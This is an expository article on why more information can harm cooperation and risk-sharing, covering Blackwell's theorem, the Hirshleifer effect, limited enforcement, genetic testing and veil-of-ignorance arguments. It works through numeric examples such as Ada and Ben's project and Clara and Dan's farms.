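# When less information sustains cooperation and risk-sharing

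## Why more information can leave everyone worse off

In economics and decision theory, the value of information is what a person can expect to gain by learning something before making a choice. Under standard assumptions, it is never negative for a person acting alone. When people's results depend on each other's choices, it can be negative, sometimes for all of them at once. An insurance pool, a partnership or a market may therefore run well only while its members don't know some particular thing, and may stop working once they find it out. Transparency means how much the participants can learn, and opacity means how little. Both terms are unclear unless we specify what the participants can learn about, because partners may see each other's results perfectly and know nothing of each other's plans.

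### A person deciding alone

Suppose an investor can pay 10 for a gamble that returns 24 or 4 with equal chance. The average return is 14, so an investor who cares only about the average pays and expects to net 4. If the investor can see the result before paying, they pay only when the return is 24, so they net 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. This raises the expected net to 7.

Learning the result could not have lowered it. A signal is any observation that carries information about something not seen directly, and after any signal the investor can still do whatever they would have done without it. For actions a, payoff u and signals s that arrive with probability p(s):

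Σ p(s) · max E[u(a) | s] ≥ max E[u(a)]

On the left side, the investor can pick the best action after each signal, while on the right they must pick one action for all cases. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on why the investor does at least as well on the left: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

David Blackwell's 1951 theorem extends this from "some information or none" to a comparison of two imperfect sources. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) states that, in finite cases, one source is at least as useful as another in every single-person decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, if a forecaster calls a coin correctly 90% of the time and each forecast has a one-in-four chance of being reversed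 at random, the result is right 70% of the time, so no decision-maker should prefer a 70% forecaster to a 90% one. When neither source is a noisy copy of the other, each is more useful for some decision.

Wheeler sets out the conditions for this result. The person must expect to choose sensibly after learning, keep the same tastes, and update beliefs by Bayes' rule. Wheeler argues that learning can leave even a lone decision-maker worse off if their uncertainty is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For groups, the most important condition is that the rest of the world does not react to what the person knows.

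### Two partners and a coin toss

Two partners, Ada and Ben, can split a gamble of the same size. Their project needs both of them to join and pay 10 each. A fair coin flip then determines who receives 24 and who receives 4, so one nets 14 and the other loses 6. Neither can force the other to join or to make a side payment.

This is a game in the economists' sense: players (Ada and Ben) choose strategies (join or stay out), and each one's payoff depends on both choices. If neither knows how the coin will fall, each expects ½ × 14 + ½ × (−6) = 4 from joining. That meets the participation constraint, the condition that a participant prefers staying in the arrangement to leaving it. Both joining is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. (Both staying out is one too, since nobody can run the project single-handed. The comparison that matters is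 between the best equilibria available with and without the news.)

If the result is announced before they decide, it becomes public information, meaning that both have it and both know they share it. The loser faces a certain loss of 6 and refuses, so both get 0. Judged ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, the announcement lowers each partner's expected payoff by 4. Judged ex post, after it is resolved, the loser is right to refuse, and the average gain gives that partner no reason to reconsider. The project is as productive as before. It yields a combined net gain of 8 however the coin lands, and a payment of 10 from winner to loser would leave each with 4. The announcement does harm only because the partners can neither make a binding agreement before the toss nor compensate each other after it.

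Private information, which only one participant has, can do the same damage. Suppose only Ada learns the result. If Ben doesn't know this, she joins only when she is the winner and expects 7, just as the lone investor did, while Ben expects to lose 3. If Ben does know that she will learn the result, he can work out that the project will go ahead only when he is the loser, so he stays out and both get 0. A lone investor can always ignore a signal, but Ada would have to convince Ben that she will ignore hers. She would gladly promise to, but he has no reason to believe her, because she would break the promise if she learned that she was the loser.

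In a game by the economist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler retells, two players who don't know the state of the world each earn 2 in the only equilibrium. If only the second player learns the state, and the first player knows that he has, there is again only one equilibrium. The second player now has a tempting action in each state, and the first player protects himself against it. As a result, the first player earns only 1 and the second at most 1.5.

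Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such comparisons are between equilibria of different games. When both situations are modeled as parts of one larger game, a player cannot end up worse off if only that player's information improves. This fits Ada's 7 when Ben suspects nothing, and it suggests that the harm comes from what the others know about her knowledge. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, similarly conclude that what counts is "interactive knowledge rather than simply knowledge per se." They give examples in which information helps everyone, only its recipient, only the player who did not get it, or nobody.

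### One constraint becomes several

To generalize Ada and Ben's problem, let u be a partner's net payoff if the project runs. Without a signal, the participation constraint is E[u] ≥ 0. With a signal s, the partner decides after seeing it, so E[u | s] ≥ 0 must hold for every s. In Ada and Ben's case, the constraint holds after one signal, where the expected payoff is 14, and fails after the other, where it is −6. The uninformed partner's constraint is the probability-weighted average of the informed partner's constraints, so it holds whenever they all hold, and can hold even when one of them fails. As long as an arrangement requires the same conduct whatever the signal, finer information can only add constraints that might fail.

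The same splitting affects people who cannot leave. An incentive constraint requires that a participant, given what they know at that moment, does not gain by breaking the arrangement. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give a card-guessing game from earlier work by Bassan and others. One player calls red or black aloud, then a second player calls. If they agree, each gets $2; if only one is right, that player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to call the opposite colour, which pays $3 on average instead of $2, and the first player also averages $3. If both have seen the card, calling the opposite colour has to be worthwhile for the second player both when the first player is wrong and when the first player is right. It is still worthwhile when the first player is wrong, but when the first player is right it earns nothing, while agreeing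 earns $2. Both players therefore call the true colour and get $2 each.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, turned this observation into a theorem. They divide a game into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game consists of the available actions, the uncertain facts that affect payoffs, the payoffs themselves, and the probabilities everyone starts from. The information structure specifies who observes which signals. Bergemann and Morris then ask what behaviour could result if an outsider could give the players any additional signals. They need only consider an outsider who privately recommends an action to each player. A pattern of behaviour is attainable if each player, knowing their own signal and recommendation, wants to follow the recommendation. They call such a pattern a Bayes correlated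 equilibrium. If no facts are uncertain, it is a correlated equilibrium, which is a rule for drawing joint recommendations that each player wants to follow after seeing only their own.

Their result is that, in every basic game, giving players more information either shrinks the set of attainable patterns or leaves it unchanged. They define "more informed" by a condition called individual sufficiency. One information structure is individually sufficient for another if the two can be combined so that a player who has seen their signal in the richer one would learn nothing more from their signal in the poorer one, either about the facts or about the others' signals in the richer one. With only one player, this is again Blackwell's ordering. In Ada and Ben's case, an outsider can have the project run every time if neither has a signal, but once both know how the coin fell, no recommendation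 will make it run at all.

Bergemann and Morris's later survey, *Information Design* (2019), has an example in which the set shrinks gradually. A firm loses 1 by investing in bad times and gains 0.55 by investing in good times. Good and bad times are equally likely, and a government wants as much investment as possible. If the firm knows nothing, the government can get it to invest all of the time in good times and 55% of the time in bad times. Under the survey's formulas, the ceiling for bad times falls to 31% if the firm has its own signal that is right 80% of the time, and to zero if the firm knows the truth. A signal that is right only 60% of the time leaves the ceiling at 55%, because it is too weak to change what the firm would do on its own.

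The theorem assumes a one-off game, a shared starting belief, and a single outsider who can commit to a rule, base it on the facts and the players' signals, and choose among equilibria. It also assumes that information is free and that the outsider can provide it in any form. A smaller set of outcomes is not necessarily worse for the players. In the investment example, the fully informed firm expects a profit of 0.275, while the government's best scheme leaves the uninformed firm with zero.

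### When the extra information is worth having

Information also lets people fit their actions to the facts. The theorem is designed to exclude this effect by letting the outsider supply anything useful. Suppose the coin in Ada and Ben's project now gives either 24 to both of them or 4 to both, with each person's costs and odds unchanged. If they must decide before learning the result, each still expects a net gain of 4. If they learn it first, they go ahead only when it is good, and each expects 7.

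Ada and Ben now agree about when to proceed. More generally, *Positive value of information in games* shows that more information benefits everyone when one combination of the payoffs the players could reach is best for all of them. In the shared-luck version, that combination is 7 and 7. In the original, no combination is best for both, because Ada would most like the project to run only when she wins, and Ben only when he does. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, extending a theorem of Marcin Pęski, show that getting more information also cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bassan and colleagues add that this result requires the players to start from common beliefs.

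Better information also lets people target punishment more accurately. If Ben could keep his 10 without Ada knowing and still collect his share, he would have little reason to pay. If Ada can see that he kept it, she can exclude him from later projects, each worth an average of 4 to him, and she need not punish a partner who paid but was unlucky. Extra knowledge can also remove bad equilibria. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) identifies collective decision rules that allow unwanted equilibria when participants know nothing of each other's private circumstances but can exclude those equilibria when participants know more.

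Even so, choices that are better for each person, given what the others do, can leave everyone worse off. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) has an example with no refusals. Each of two players has a private number θ between −1 and 1 and picks an action a, for a payoff of θa + ½ab − ½a² − b², where b is the other player's action. Because of the last term, a large action in either direction harms the other player. Without communication, each plays a = θ. If they learn each other's numbers exactly, each adjusts to the other and their actions vary more widely. The average payoff, calculated from this formula, falls from −0.33 to −0.52 for a player with θ = 0 and from 0.17 to −0.07 for one with θ = 1, and every player in between also loses.

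Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, provide some laboratory evidence on whether people foresee such losses. Students in Berkeley bid in pairs for ten rounds of a sealed-bid auction in which the winner paid their own bid. In some pairs both bidders saw both valuations, and in others each saw only their own. Average profits were 5.91 with the valuations disclosed and 8.04 without. Yet many bidders had asked for disclosure beforehand, about half according to the paper's text and 72 of 105 according to its breakdown of profits. Bidders most averse to unknown odds were the most likely to want it. The experiment is a limited test of mutual harm because the seller gains whatever the bidders lose. The theory also predicts the loss only under some ways of generating the valuations, chiefly when they tend to be high or low together.

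### Four things that may be hidden

Ada and Ben's coin lands by chance, so hiding the result doesn't conceal any misconduct. Fires and illnesses are similar, and early news of them can undo insurance much as the announcement undid the project.

Past actions are different because people consider who will find out before they act, as Ben does when he decides whether to pay his 10 each month. Monitoring refers to the signals from which participants learn about each other's past actions. It deters cheating, but the timing and frequency of the reports also matter.

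*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player may be able to learn the other's chosen strategy before moving. If the first player is certain to learn it, the other chooses a strategy that cannot be exploited, and both get 0, less than either would have got if the choice had stayed secret.

The quality of an asset or a partner is already fixed when people deal with each other, and often one side knows it. George Akerlof's used-car market, which Wheeler recounts, breaks down because buyers fear that sellers know which cars are bad. Wheeler notes that the market can be repaired either by telling buyers what sellers know or by making sellers as ignorant as buyers. People often learn a partner's hidden quality by working together. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2010 model by Bruno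 Strulovici that is close to Ada and Ben's case. In the model, a group must agree unanimously to keep trying something risky. When one member's success reveals that another is bound to lose, the member who would lose vetoes continuing.

Zhang's own model concerns a person who joins a partner's activity partly as a favour, and who is worse off if the partner attributes this to self-interest. Signs of enjoyment make the partner more likely to do so, so the person stops joining on days when they would rather not. If they joined only on days when they wanted to, the partner would know they were acting out of self-interest, so they stop altogether. In simulations fitted to couples' diaries, the pair's joint payoff over 84 days was 14.8% lower when feedback came from taking part than when there was no feedback. The reduction was smaller, at 8.4%, when feedback reached them whether or not they took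 part, because it could still correct their beliefs after the activity had stopped.

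## How early news removes insurance

Ada and Ben lost a productive project because they learned too early how the coin would fall. Early news can also harm people who have no joint project and only want to decide who will bear a loss. People who dislike risk gain by sharing it, but the lucky will agree to share it only before they learn that they are lucky. Economists call the loss of this opportunity the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing the effect first and Hirshleifer with formalizing it.

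### Two farmers and a forecast

Clara and Dan farm on opposite sides of a valley. This year's weather will favour one side or the other, with equal odds. The farmer on the favoured side will harvest 100 sacks of grain, and the other will harvest 36. Each gets utility √c from consuming c sacks, so each extra sack adds less utility than the one before. Both farmers are therefore risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

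If they don't cooperate, each has an expected utility of ½√100 + ½√36 = 8. A guaranteed 64 sacks, the gamble's certainty equivalent, would be just as good, since √64 = 8. If they agree in advance to split whatever they harvest, each gets (100 + 36)/2 = 68 for certain. Removing the risk is therefore worth 4 sacks to each of them, even though pooling adds no grain.

Suppose a perfect public forecast arrives before the farmers have agreed to pool. The farmer who is about to harvest 100 sacks would give up 32 by pooling and get nothing in return, so he or she refuses, and each farmer eats their own harvest. Before the forecast, each had an equal chance of harvesting 100 or 36, so each is back to the equivalent of a certain 64 sacks.

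A forecast that is right 75% of the time leaves some risk to insure. If it favours Clara, her expected harvest is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 36 = 84, and Dan's is 52. Suppose they trade at fair odds, so that a promise of one sack if Clara's side does well trades for 0.75 of a sack, and a promise of one sack if Dan's side does well for 0.25. Each can then exchange an uncertain harvest for its average, a sure 84 for Clara and a sure 52 for Dan. Before the forecast, each farmer is equally likely to be favoured, so the expected utility is ½√84 + ½√52 ≈ 8.188. Squaring this gives a certainty equivalent of about 67.

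The result doesn't depend much on fair odds. Without insurance, the favoured farmer expects a utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 and will accept any sure amount above 81. The other farmer expects 7 and will accept any sure amount above 49. If the favoured farmer always gets the same amount within these limits, the certainty equivalent before the forecast is between 66.6 and 67.4.

With fair odds and a forecast that is right with probability q, the certainty equivalent is

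34 + ½√((36 + 64q)(100 − 64q))

| Accuracy of the forecast | Favoured farmer gets | Other farmer gets | Certainty equivalent before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 75% | 84 | 52 | 67.0 |
| 90% | 93.6 | 42.4 | 65.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 36 | 64 |

When the forecast is 75% accurate, the farmers can still insure against it being wrong, but it is too late to insure against it being unfavourable to them. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 75% leaves each farmer worse off by about 1 sack, and raising it from 75% to 100% by another 3.

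### Why people still pay for forecasts

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, compared a forecast's value to one person with its value to a community. In the paper's main example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and has a 60% chance of having 200 next year and a 40% chance of having 80. People can trade claims to future corn, but they can't store it or grow more. If they all learn next year's harvest in advance, prices change but nobody's consumption does, because everyone started with the same prospects. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast.

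A person who learns the news secretly does much better, at other people's expense. They can sell their claims to corn in the outcome that won't happen, at the old price, to people who still think it might. By Hirshleifer's utility figures, this is as good as having 40% more corn in both years. If they put all their wealth into the right claims before publishing the news, it is as good as having almost twice as much.

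Hirshleifer wrote that when people's prospects differ, a community of risk-averse people "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the outcome before they trade. Clara and Dan would each pay up to 4 sacks. But each would also like to be the only one to see the forecast. If Clara saw it and Dan suspected nothing, she would pool with him in her bad years and refuse in her good ones. Her certainty equivalent would rise from 68 to 83, and Dan's would fall to 51.

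### When better public information harms everyone

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, looked for general conditions under which better public information makes everyone worse off. In this setting, people share risks in competitive markets and trade only after they all see the same signal. Hatchondo lists three situations in which the harm typically follows: the economy has no aggregate risk, some people are risk-neutral, or the economy behaves as if it had a single representative agent.

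Having no aggregate risk means that the total is fixed and only its division is uncertain, as with Clara and Dan's 136 sacks. After a signal s, each person can insure fully and ends up with E[y | s], their expected harvest given the signal. Without the signal, they would have had E[y]. The average of E[y | s] over all signals is E[y], so the signal replaces a sure amount with a gamble that has the same average. For any risk-averse person,

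Σ p(s) · u(E[y | s]) ≤ u(E[y])

A more accurate signal spreads out the values of E[y | s] and lowers the left side further.

Risk-neutral people care only about averages, so they are willing to take on other people's risks at fair odds. If they have enough wealth, each risk-averse person can again exchange an uncertain harvest for its average, and the same inequality applies. The risk-neutral people break even on average with or without the signal.

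An economy has a representative agent if its total demand for consumption in each possible outcome equals that of one imaginary person who owned everything. This is true of farmers with utility √c even when the total harvest varies. Suppose Clara harvests 100 and Dan 44 in a wet year, while Clara harvests 36 and Dan 64 in a dry one, with equal odds. If they trade before knowing the weather, competitive prices give Clara about 54% of the total in either case. Her certainty equivalent is 65.6 and Dan's is 55.4. If they learn the weather first, they can't trade, and their certainty equivalents fall to 64 and 53.5. The imaginary owner of both farms eats 144 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one, with or without early news, and so is indifferent to it. Schlee calls the representative agent "normatively unrepresentative" for this reason, and warns that economists who judge information by its effect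 on this agent may seriously misjudge its effect on real people.

Campbell's *Blackwell's Ordering and Public Information* reaches a more general result by dropping the assumption that competitive prices decide who gets what. It considers every allocation that people would still accept after the news. Among these, more public information in Blackwell's sense is always worse. For any allocation possible with more information, some allocation possible with less is preferable ex ante. As with Ada and Ben, this is because more information means that more participation constraints have to hold.

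### Insuring before the news

If Clara and Dan sign a binding agreement before the forecast, each gets 68 however accurate the forecast is. They sign without knowing which of them will be lucky, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Hirshleifer considered this timing more realistic for financial markets, where people trade continually and have usually adjusted to their risks before the next piece of news. In that case, people who have the same beliefs have no reason to want or fear public news that doesn't affect production.

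The protection depends on people knowing that news is coming. Hatchondo describes evidence from the US Federal Reserve, which normally announces interest rates on dates it publishes in advance. In January and April 2001, it cut rates without waiting for the next scheduled meeting. Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before these two cuts. They concluded that the surprise cuts may have harmed people who would otherwise have insured themselves. This conclusion holds only if some of the usual trading is for insurance, and we can't tell insurance from speculation by trading volumes alone.

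### When the available contracts are too crude

Real markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't buy a separate contract for every possible outcome. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) gives an example in which information in such a market can help or harm, depending on what it is about. Two people have only two assets to trade and face two independent shocks, each of which raises one person's income and lowers the other's. Without information, they can insure against most of the first shock and none of the second.

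The loss from leaving a shock uninsured is proportional to the square of its size. Suppose the first shock is 10 and the second is 3, so the full losses are 100 and 9. With one choice of asset payoffs, the uninformed pair can avoid 90% of the first loss, leaving a total loss of 10 + 9 = 19.

If a public signal reveals the first shock before the two people trade, they can no longer insure it and lose the full 100. Knowing the first shock does let them insure the second, which requires trading in opposite directions depending on the first. This saves them only 9, so the total loss rises from 19 to 100. If the signal reveals the second shock instead, they bear its loss of 9, as they would have anyway, but they can now use both assets to insure the first shock completely. The total loss falls from 19 to 9, and both people are better off.

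Gottardi and Rahi prove that this ambiguity is typical. In almost any economy whose markets are incomplete enough, one small change in public information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off. They also compare the market with an imaginary planner who has the same assets and information. After almost any change in information, the planner could make everyone better off than before, partly because the planner can keep existing insurance in place and use the news to add more. Competitive markets generally can't do this because asset prices adjust to the news before people trade.

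### News that people can act on

A forecast is more useful if people can act on it. Suppose the farmer who is due for a poor harvest can, if warned, protect enough of the crop to end up with 49 sacks instead of 36, after all costs. Even if the warning prevents any pooling, each farmer's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5, which is equivalent to 72.25 sacks. This is more than the 68 they would each get by pooling without a warning. The break-even point is about 42 sacks, so they would prefer no warning if it saved fewer than about 6. If they agreed to pool before getting the warning, each would get 74.5 sacks.

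In a similar case in Hirshleifer's paper, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 units next year, but must choose in advance whether the corn will arrive if that year is good or if it is bad. If everyone learns which kind of year is coming, they all choose correctly and nobody wastes the investment. But a person who learns it secretly still invests for the outcome that won't happen, because claims to corn in that outcome still sell for more.

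Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, treat the value of information in general as a trade-off between better individual decisions and lost opportunities to share risk. Hatchondo describes another of their models, in which information about risks that nobody can trade is always valuable because there is no insurance for it to remove.

In Hatchondo's own model, more information also has a benefit, which works through people's beliefs. Poorer investors mind risk more, so richer ones should insure them by buying their shares. But someone with a low income infers that many others are also poor and keen to sell, so they take the current share price as a sign that the shares have good prospects, and hold on to them. Richer investors make the opposite inference and buy too little. As both groups receive more signals, their beliefs converge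 and they trade more. In some cases this benefit outweighs the Hirshleifer effect.

### When nobody can enforce the agreement

So far, Clara and Dan could count on each other once they had signed. Suppose instead that they face the same odds every year and that no court will enforce their pool. After each harvest, the farmer with 100 sacks can refuse to hand over 32. If either one refuses, they never pool again. The lucky farmer weighs giving up 32 sacks now against the value of insurance in every later year.

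The sacrifice is √100 − √68 = 1.754 in utility. In each later year, pooling gives a utility of √68 = 8.246 instead of an average of 8, a gain of 0.246. Let d be the weight a farmer puts on next year's utility relative to this year's, with d² for the year after, and so on. The participation constraint is

0.246 × (d + d² + d³ + …) ≥ 1.754

The sum in brackets is d/(1 − d), so the constraint holds if d is at least 0.877. At d = 0.9, the future gains are worth 2.216, and the lucky farmer pays.

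Now add a perfect forecast of next year's harvest, which arrives every year after the harvest and before anyone pays. If the lucky farmer learns that next year will also be good, staying in the pool means sacrificing 1.754 again next year. The benefits start only in the year after that:

−0.9 × 1.754 + 0.246 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.416

This is far less than the 1.754 the farmer has to give up now, so the farmer leaves. If the forecast is bad, pooling will raise next year's utility from 6 to 8.246, and the future is worth 4.016, so the farmer willingly contributes.

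The average of 0.416 and 4.016 is 2.216, the value without a forecast. As with Ada and Ben, a good average is no longer enough. Full pooling now requires d to be at least 0.936. If d is 0.9, even a forecast that is right 63% of the time prevents full pooling. The farmers may still be able to agree on a smaller payment when the forecast is good.

Signing the agreement before the news arrives would not protect them here, because it lasts only as long as everyone wants to stay. A promise to ignore the forecast has the same weakness as Ada's promise to ignore hers.

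### How public and private signals interact

Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, study a version with many households, or many small countries, whose agreements no higher authority can enforce. Each has a high or low income every year and receives two signals about next year's income. Everyone sees the public signal, while only the household sees the private one. Households then decide whether to stay or to leave forever. A household stays if

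u(consumption now) + d · E[utility from staying | signals] ≥ u(income now) + d · E[utility alone | signals]

In the simplest form of the model, this year's payments can't depend on earlier years. They also can't depend on the private signals, because households would report whichever signal got them more consumption. Households with the same income and public signal must therefore get the same terms, and those terms must be good enough to keep the households most tempted to leave, which are those with high incomes and good private news. The more accurate the private signal, the more of their income these households must keep. That leaves less for households with low incomes, so Denderski and Stoltenberg find that better private information always reduces welfare when these participation constraints bind.

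A better public signal can increase or reduce insurance. Suppose first that the private signal is useless. If the public signal is right 70% of the time, a household that starts with a 50% chance of a high income next year will put it at 70% after good news and 30% after bad. Good news makes a household harder to keep in the arrangement, and bad news makes it easier to keep by the same amount of utility. But the household with good news is already consuming more, so each extra unit of consumption adds less to its utility. Keeping it therefore takes more extra consumption than the arrangement saves on the household with bad news, and payments to the unlucky fall.

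If the private signal is right 90% of the time, a household with good private news starts from 90%. The same public signal raises this to about 95% if it is good and lowers it to about 79% if it is bad. The temptation to leave therefore falls much more after bad public news than it rises after good, and the arrangement can collect more for the unlucky. Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that better public information helps once private information is accurate enough. In their example, the two effects cancel when the private signal is right 70% of the time.

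The same pattern appears in two-period models where payments can depend on past events, and in ones where households are rewarded for reporting their private signals truthfully.

They also found that, among 70 countries, those with medium-quality public data shared less risk than those with either poor or good data. This held after controlling for differences such as development and financial openness. They argue that this is mainly because some countries keep more information to themselves than others, rather than because improving poor data would at first do harm. In their model, better public data helps every group, and disclosure by countries of what they know would improve risk-sharing ten times as much as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund.

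*On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2015), an earlier version of the 2017 paper, estimates that better public data in developing countries would bring gains of up to 0.83% of annual consumption there and up to 0.26% in industrial countries. These estimates depend heavily on the model. Nobody can observe how much countries privately know, so the 2017 paper infers it by choosing the accuracy of private information that makes the model match how much risk countries actually share.

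### News about a risk that everyone shares

Public news can undermine insurance even when it reveals nothing about who will be lucky. Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg (2009), in *Policy Announcements and Welfare*, give an example with two periods. In each period, half the population has a high income and half a low one, regardless of what they had before. In the second period, the government will either tax away everything or tax nothing, with equal probability. People can refuse to share in the first period, but if they agree to share, they must also do so in the second.

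Suppose incomes are 100 and 36, utility is √c, and both periods have equal weight. If people don't know which policy is coming, the best arrangement has those with high incomes give up about 13 in the first period because they may need insurance in the second. If they learn that there will be no tax, insurance is more valuable, and they are willing to give up 19. If they learn that the government will take everything, they have nothing left to insure and give up nothing.

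The 19 doesn't make up for the zero. People with high incomes are equally well off with or without the announcement, because in both cases the arrangement leaves them as well off as if they had refused it. For people with low incomes, the announcement lowers expected utility over both periods from 10.49 to 10.42, partly because they receive less on average in the first period and partly because what they receive varies more.

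This differs from Hirshleifer's case, in which binding contracts don't prevent the harm if people sign them after the news. Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg show that the announcement would make no difference if people could fully enforce their insurance. They also apply the argument to central banks that announce inflation targets. In a model fitted to US data, disclosure does harm equal to 18% of the gain from eliminating economy-wide fluctuations. For reasonable degrees of risk aversion, this exceeds the benefit of letting firms set more accurate prices. The model represents all the shortcomings of real financial markets as people's freedom to walk away from insurance, so the 18% is best read as a sign that the effect could be large.

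### When only one side knows

Clara and Dan both see the forecast for their valley. This problem differs from adverse selection, in which one side of a deal knows more than the other and the people most eager to accept an offer are the least profitable to serve. Both problems reduce insurance, but disclosure affects them differently.

Suppose Clara wants to buy full cover from a risk-neutral insurer, and only she sees a forecast that is right 75% of the time. If she always bought, the insurer could guarantee her 68 sacks and break even. But after a good forecast she won't accept less than 81, so she buys only after a bad one. Her average harvest is then 52, and the insurer can guarantee no more than that. Her expected utility is ½ × 9 + ½√52 = 8.106, equivalent to a guaranteed 65.7 sacks. If the insurer could see the forecast too, it would guarantee her 84 sacks after a good forecast and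 52 after a bad one, which would bring her back to the equivalent of about 67. If neither could see it, she would get 68.

Making Clara's private forecast public therefore helps her, as disclosure would in the used-car market, although it would be better still if nobody had the forecast. When both sides already know the same things, as in the valley, disclosure brings no such gain. The figures assume that the insurer sells only full cover. If it also sold partial cover, Clara might buy some even after a good forecast, and the loss would be smaller.

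*Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which only the insurer can learn about the customer's risk. An insurer that knew a loss was certain wouldn't offer a policy, so a customer who receives an offer can infer that the risk is lower than it seemed and will no longer pay a premium based on the original odds. The insurer therefore gains nothing from the information and won't pay for it, whatever those odds were.

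### Genetic tests

Before people buy insurance, genetic tests can reveal whether they are likely to fall ill. Certain mutations in the BRCA1 gene, for example, greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In a survey by Lerman and colleagues, which Hatchondo cites, 57% of the people interviewed in affected families declined a free test. One reason against testing was the risk of losing health insurance. Quaid and Morris found similar behaviour among people who could have had a free test for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder.

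These findings suggest that some people foresee the Hirshleifer effect and avoid information to escape it. The 57% includes people who refused for any reason, so the share who refused because of insurance is at most 57%. The figure also doesn't measure how much insurance people bought or lost. Refusing the test has a medical downside, because someone who knows they carry a BRCA1 mutation can have more frequent screening or preventive surgery. Like the farmer who could protect the crop if warned, a person considering the test would do best to secure insurance first and take the test afterwards.

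In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibited health insurers from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set premiums. It did not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

A ban of this kind protects people with bad results, but those with good results still know them and may buy less cover. If many do, a law meant to prevent the Hirshleifer effect causes adverse selection, and Clara's example suggests that this can be worse than letting both sides see the results. The danger is greatest where people can choose whether to buy insurance and how much. If everyone must belong to the same pool on the same terms, people with good results can't leave, and a test doesn't reduce anyone's insurance.

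## Agreements made before anyone knows their own position

Clara and Dan can insure each other fully if they sign before either knows who will have to pay. Philosophers and economists have applied the same idea to the rules of whole societies. Some ask readers to imagine not knowing their own place in society, as a test of whether a rule is fair. Others study people who really don't know how a rule will affect them, and who may agree to it now even if they would refuse once they found out.

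### An equal chance of every position

The economist John Harsanyi, in papers published in 1953 and 1955, asked which rule someone would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, with that person's tastes as well as their income. If uᵢ(R) is person i's utility under rule R, and there are n people, the chooser's expected utility is

(u₁(R) + u₂(R) + … + uₙ(R)) / n

This is also the society's average utility, so the chooser picks the rule with the highest average. The 1955 paper reaches a similar result without the imagined lottery. It assumes that individuals and society as a whole rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

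Harsanyi's rule still gives weight to equality, because goods usually add more utility for people who have little. It therefore favours Clara and Dan's pool.

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), put the choosers behind a thicker "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, they don't know their own or anyone else's status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They also don't know the odds of landing in each position. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then require fair equality of opportunity and accept inequalities only if these were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). For income and wealth, this amounts to maximin, choosing the rule whose worst position is as good as possible.

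Harsanyi and Rawls would both approve of the farmers' pool. They disagree when protecting the worst-off is expensive. Suppose the farmers work less hard when they share, so that an equal split gives each of them X sacks instead of 68. Harsanyi's chooser accepts the split if X is above 64, while maximin accepts it if X is above 36. At 49 sacks, sharing lowers average utility from 8 to 7 but gives the unlucky farmer 13 more sacks. (Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions and people's prospects over a lifetime, so a single harvest is only an illustration.)

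A more cautious version of Harsanyi's chooser comes closer to Rawls's position. Economists often write utility as c^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. The farmers' √c corresponds to r = ½. The smallest acceptable split is about 53 sacks at r = 2 and 43 at r = 5, and it approaches 36 only as r grows without limit. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by Rawls's rule, because it would make a person refuse a much better job in another city if the flight there might crash.

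Rawls's case doesn't depend on people being that timid in general, because without odds the chooser has no average to calculate. Harsanyi thought that a person with no reason to consider one position likelier than another should treat them all as equally likely, and much of the dispute is about this step. Rawls also stressed that the choice is final, so people must expect to be able to keep the agreement wherever they end up. Someone with a poor life will struggle to honour a rule whose only defence is that others gain more from it. A utilitarian can reply that resentment and broken agreements also lower average utility, so they already count against such a rule.

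### Rules that last longer than anyone can foresee

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), started from uncertainty that voters really face. A voter deciding on one tax usually knows what it will cost them, but a voter choosing the rule by which the community will settle its taxes for decades can't tell how often they will be on the losing side. Selfish people may therefore agree unanimously on a voting rule, even though they will disagree when they later vote under it.

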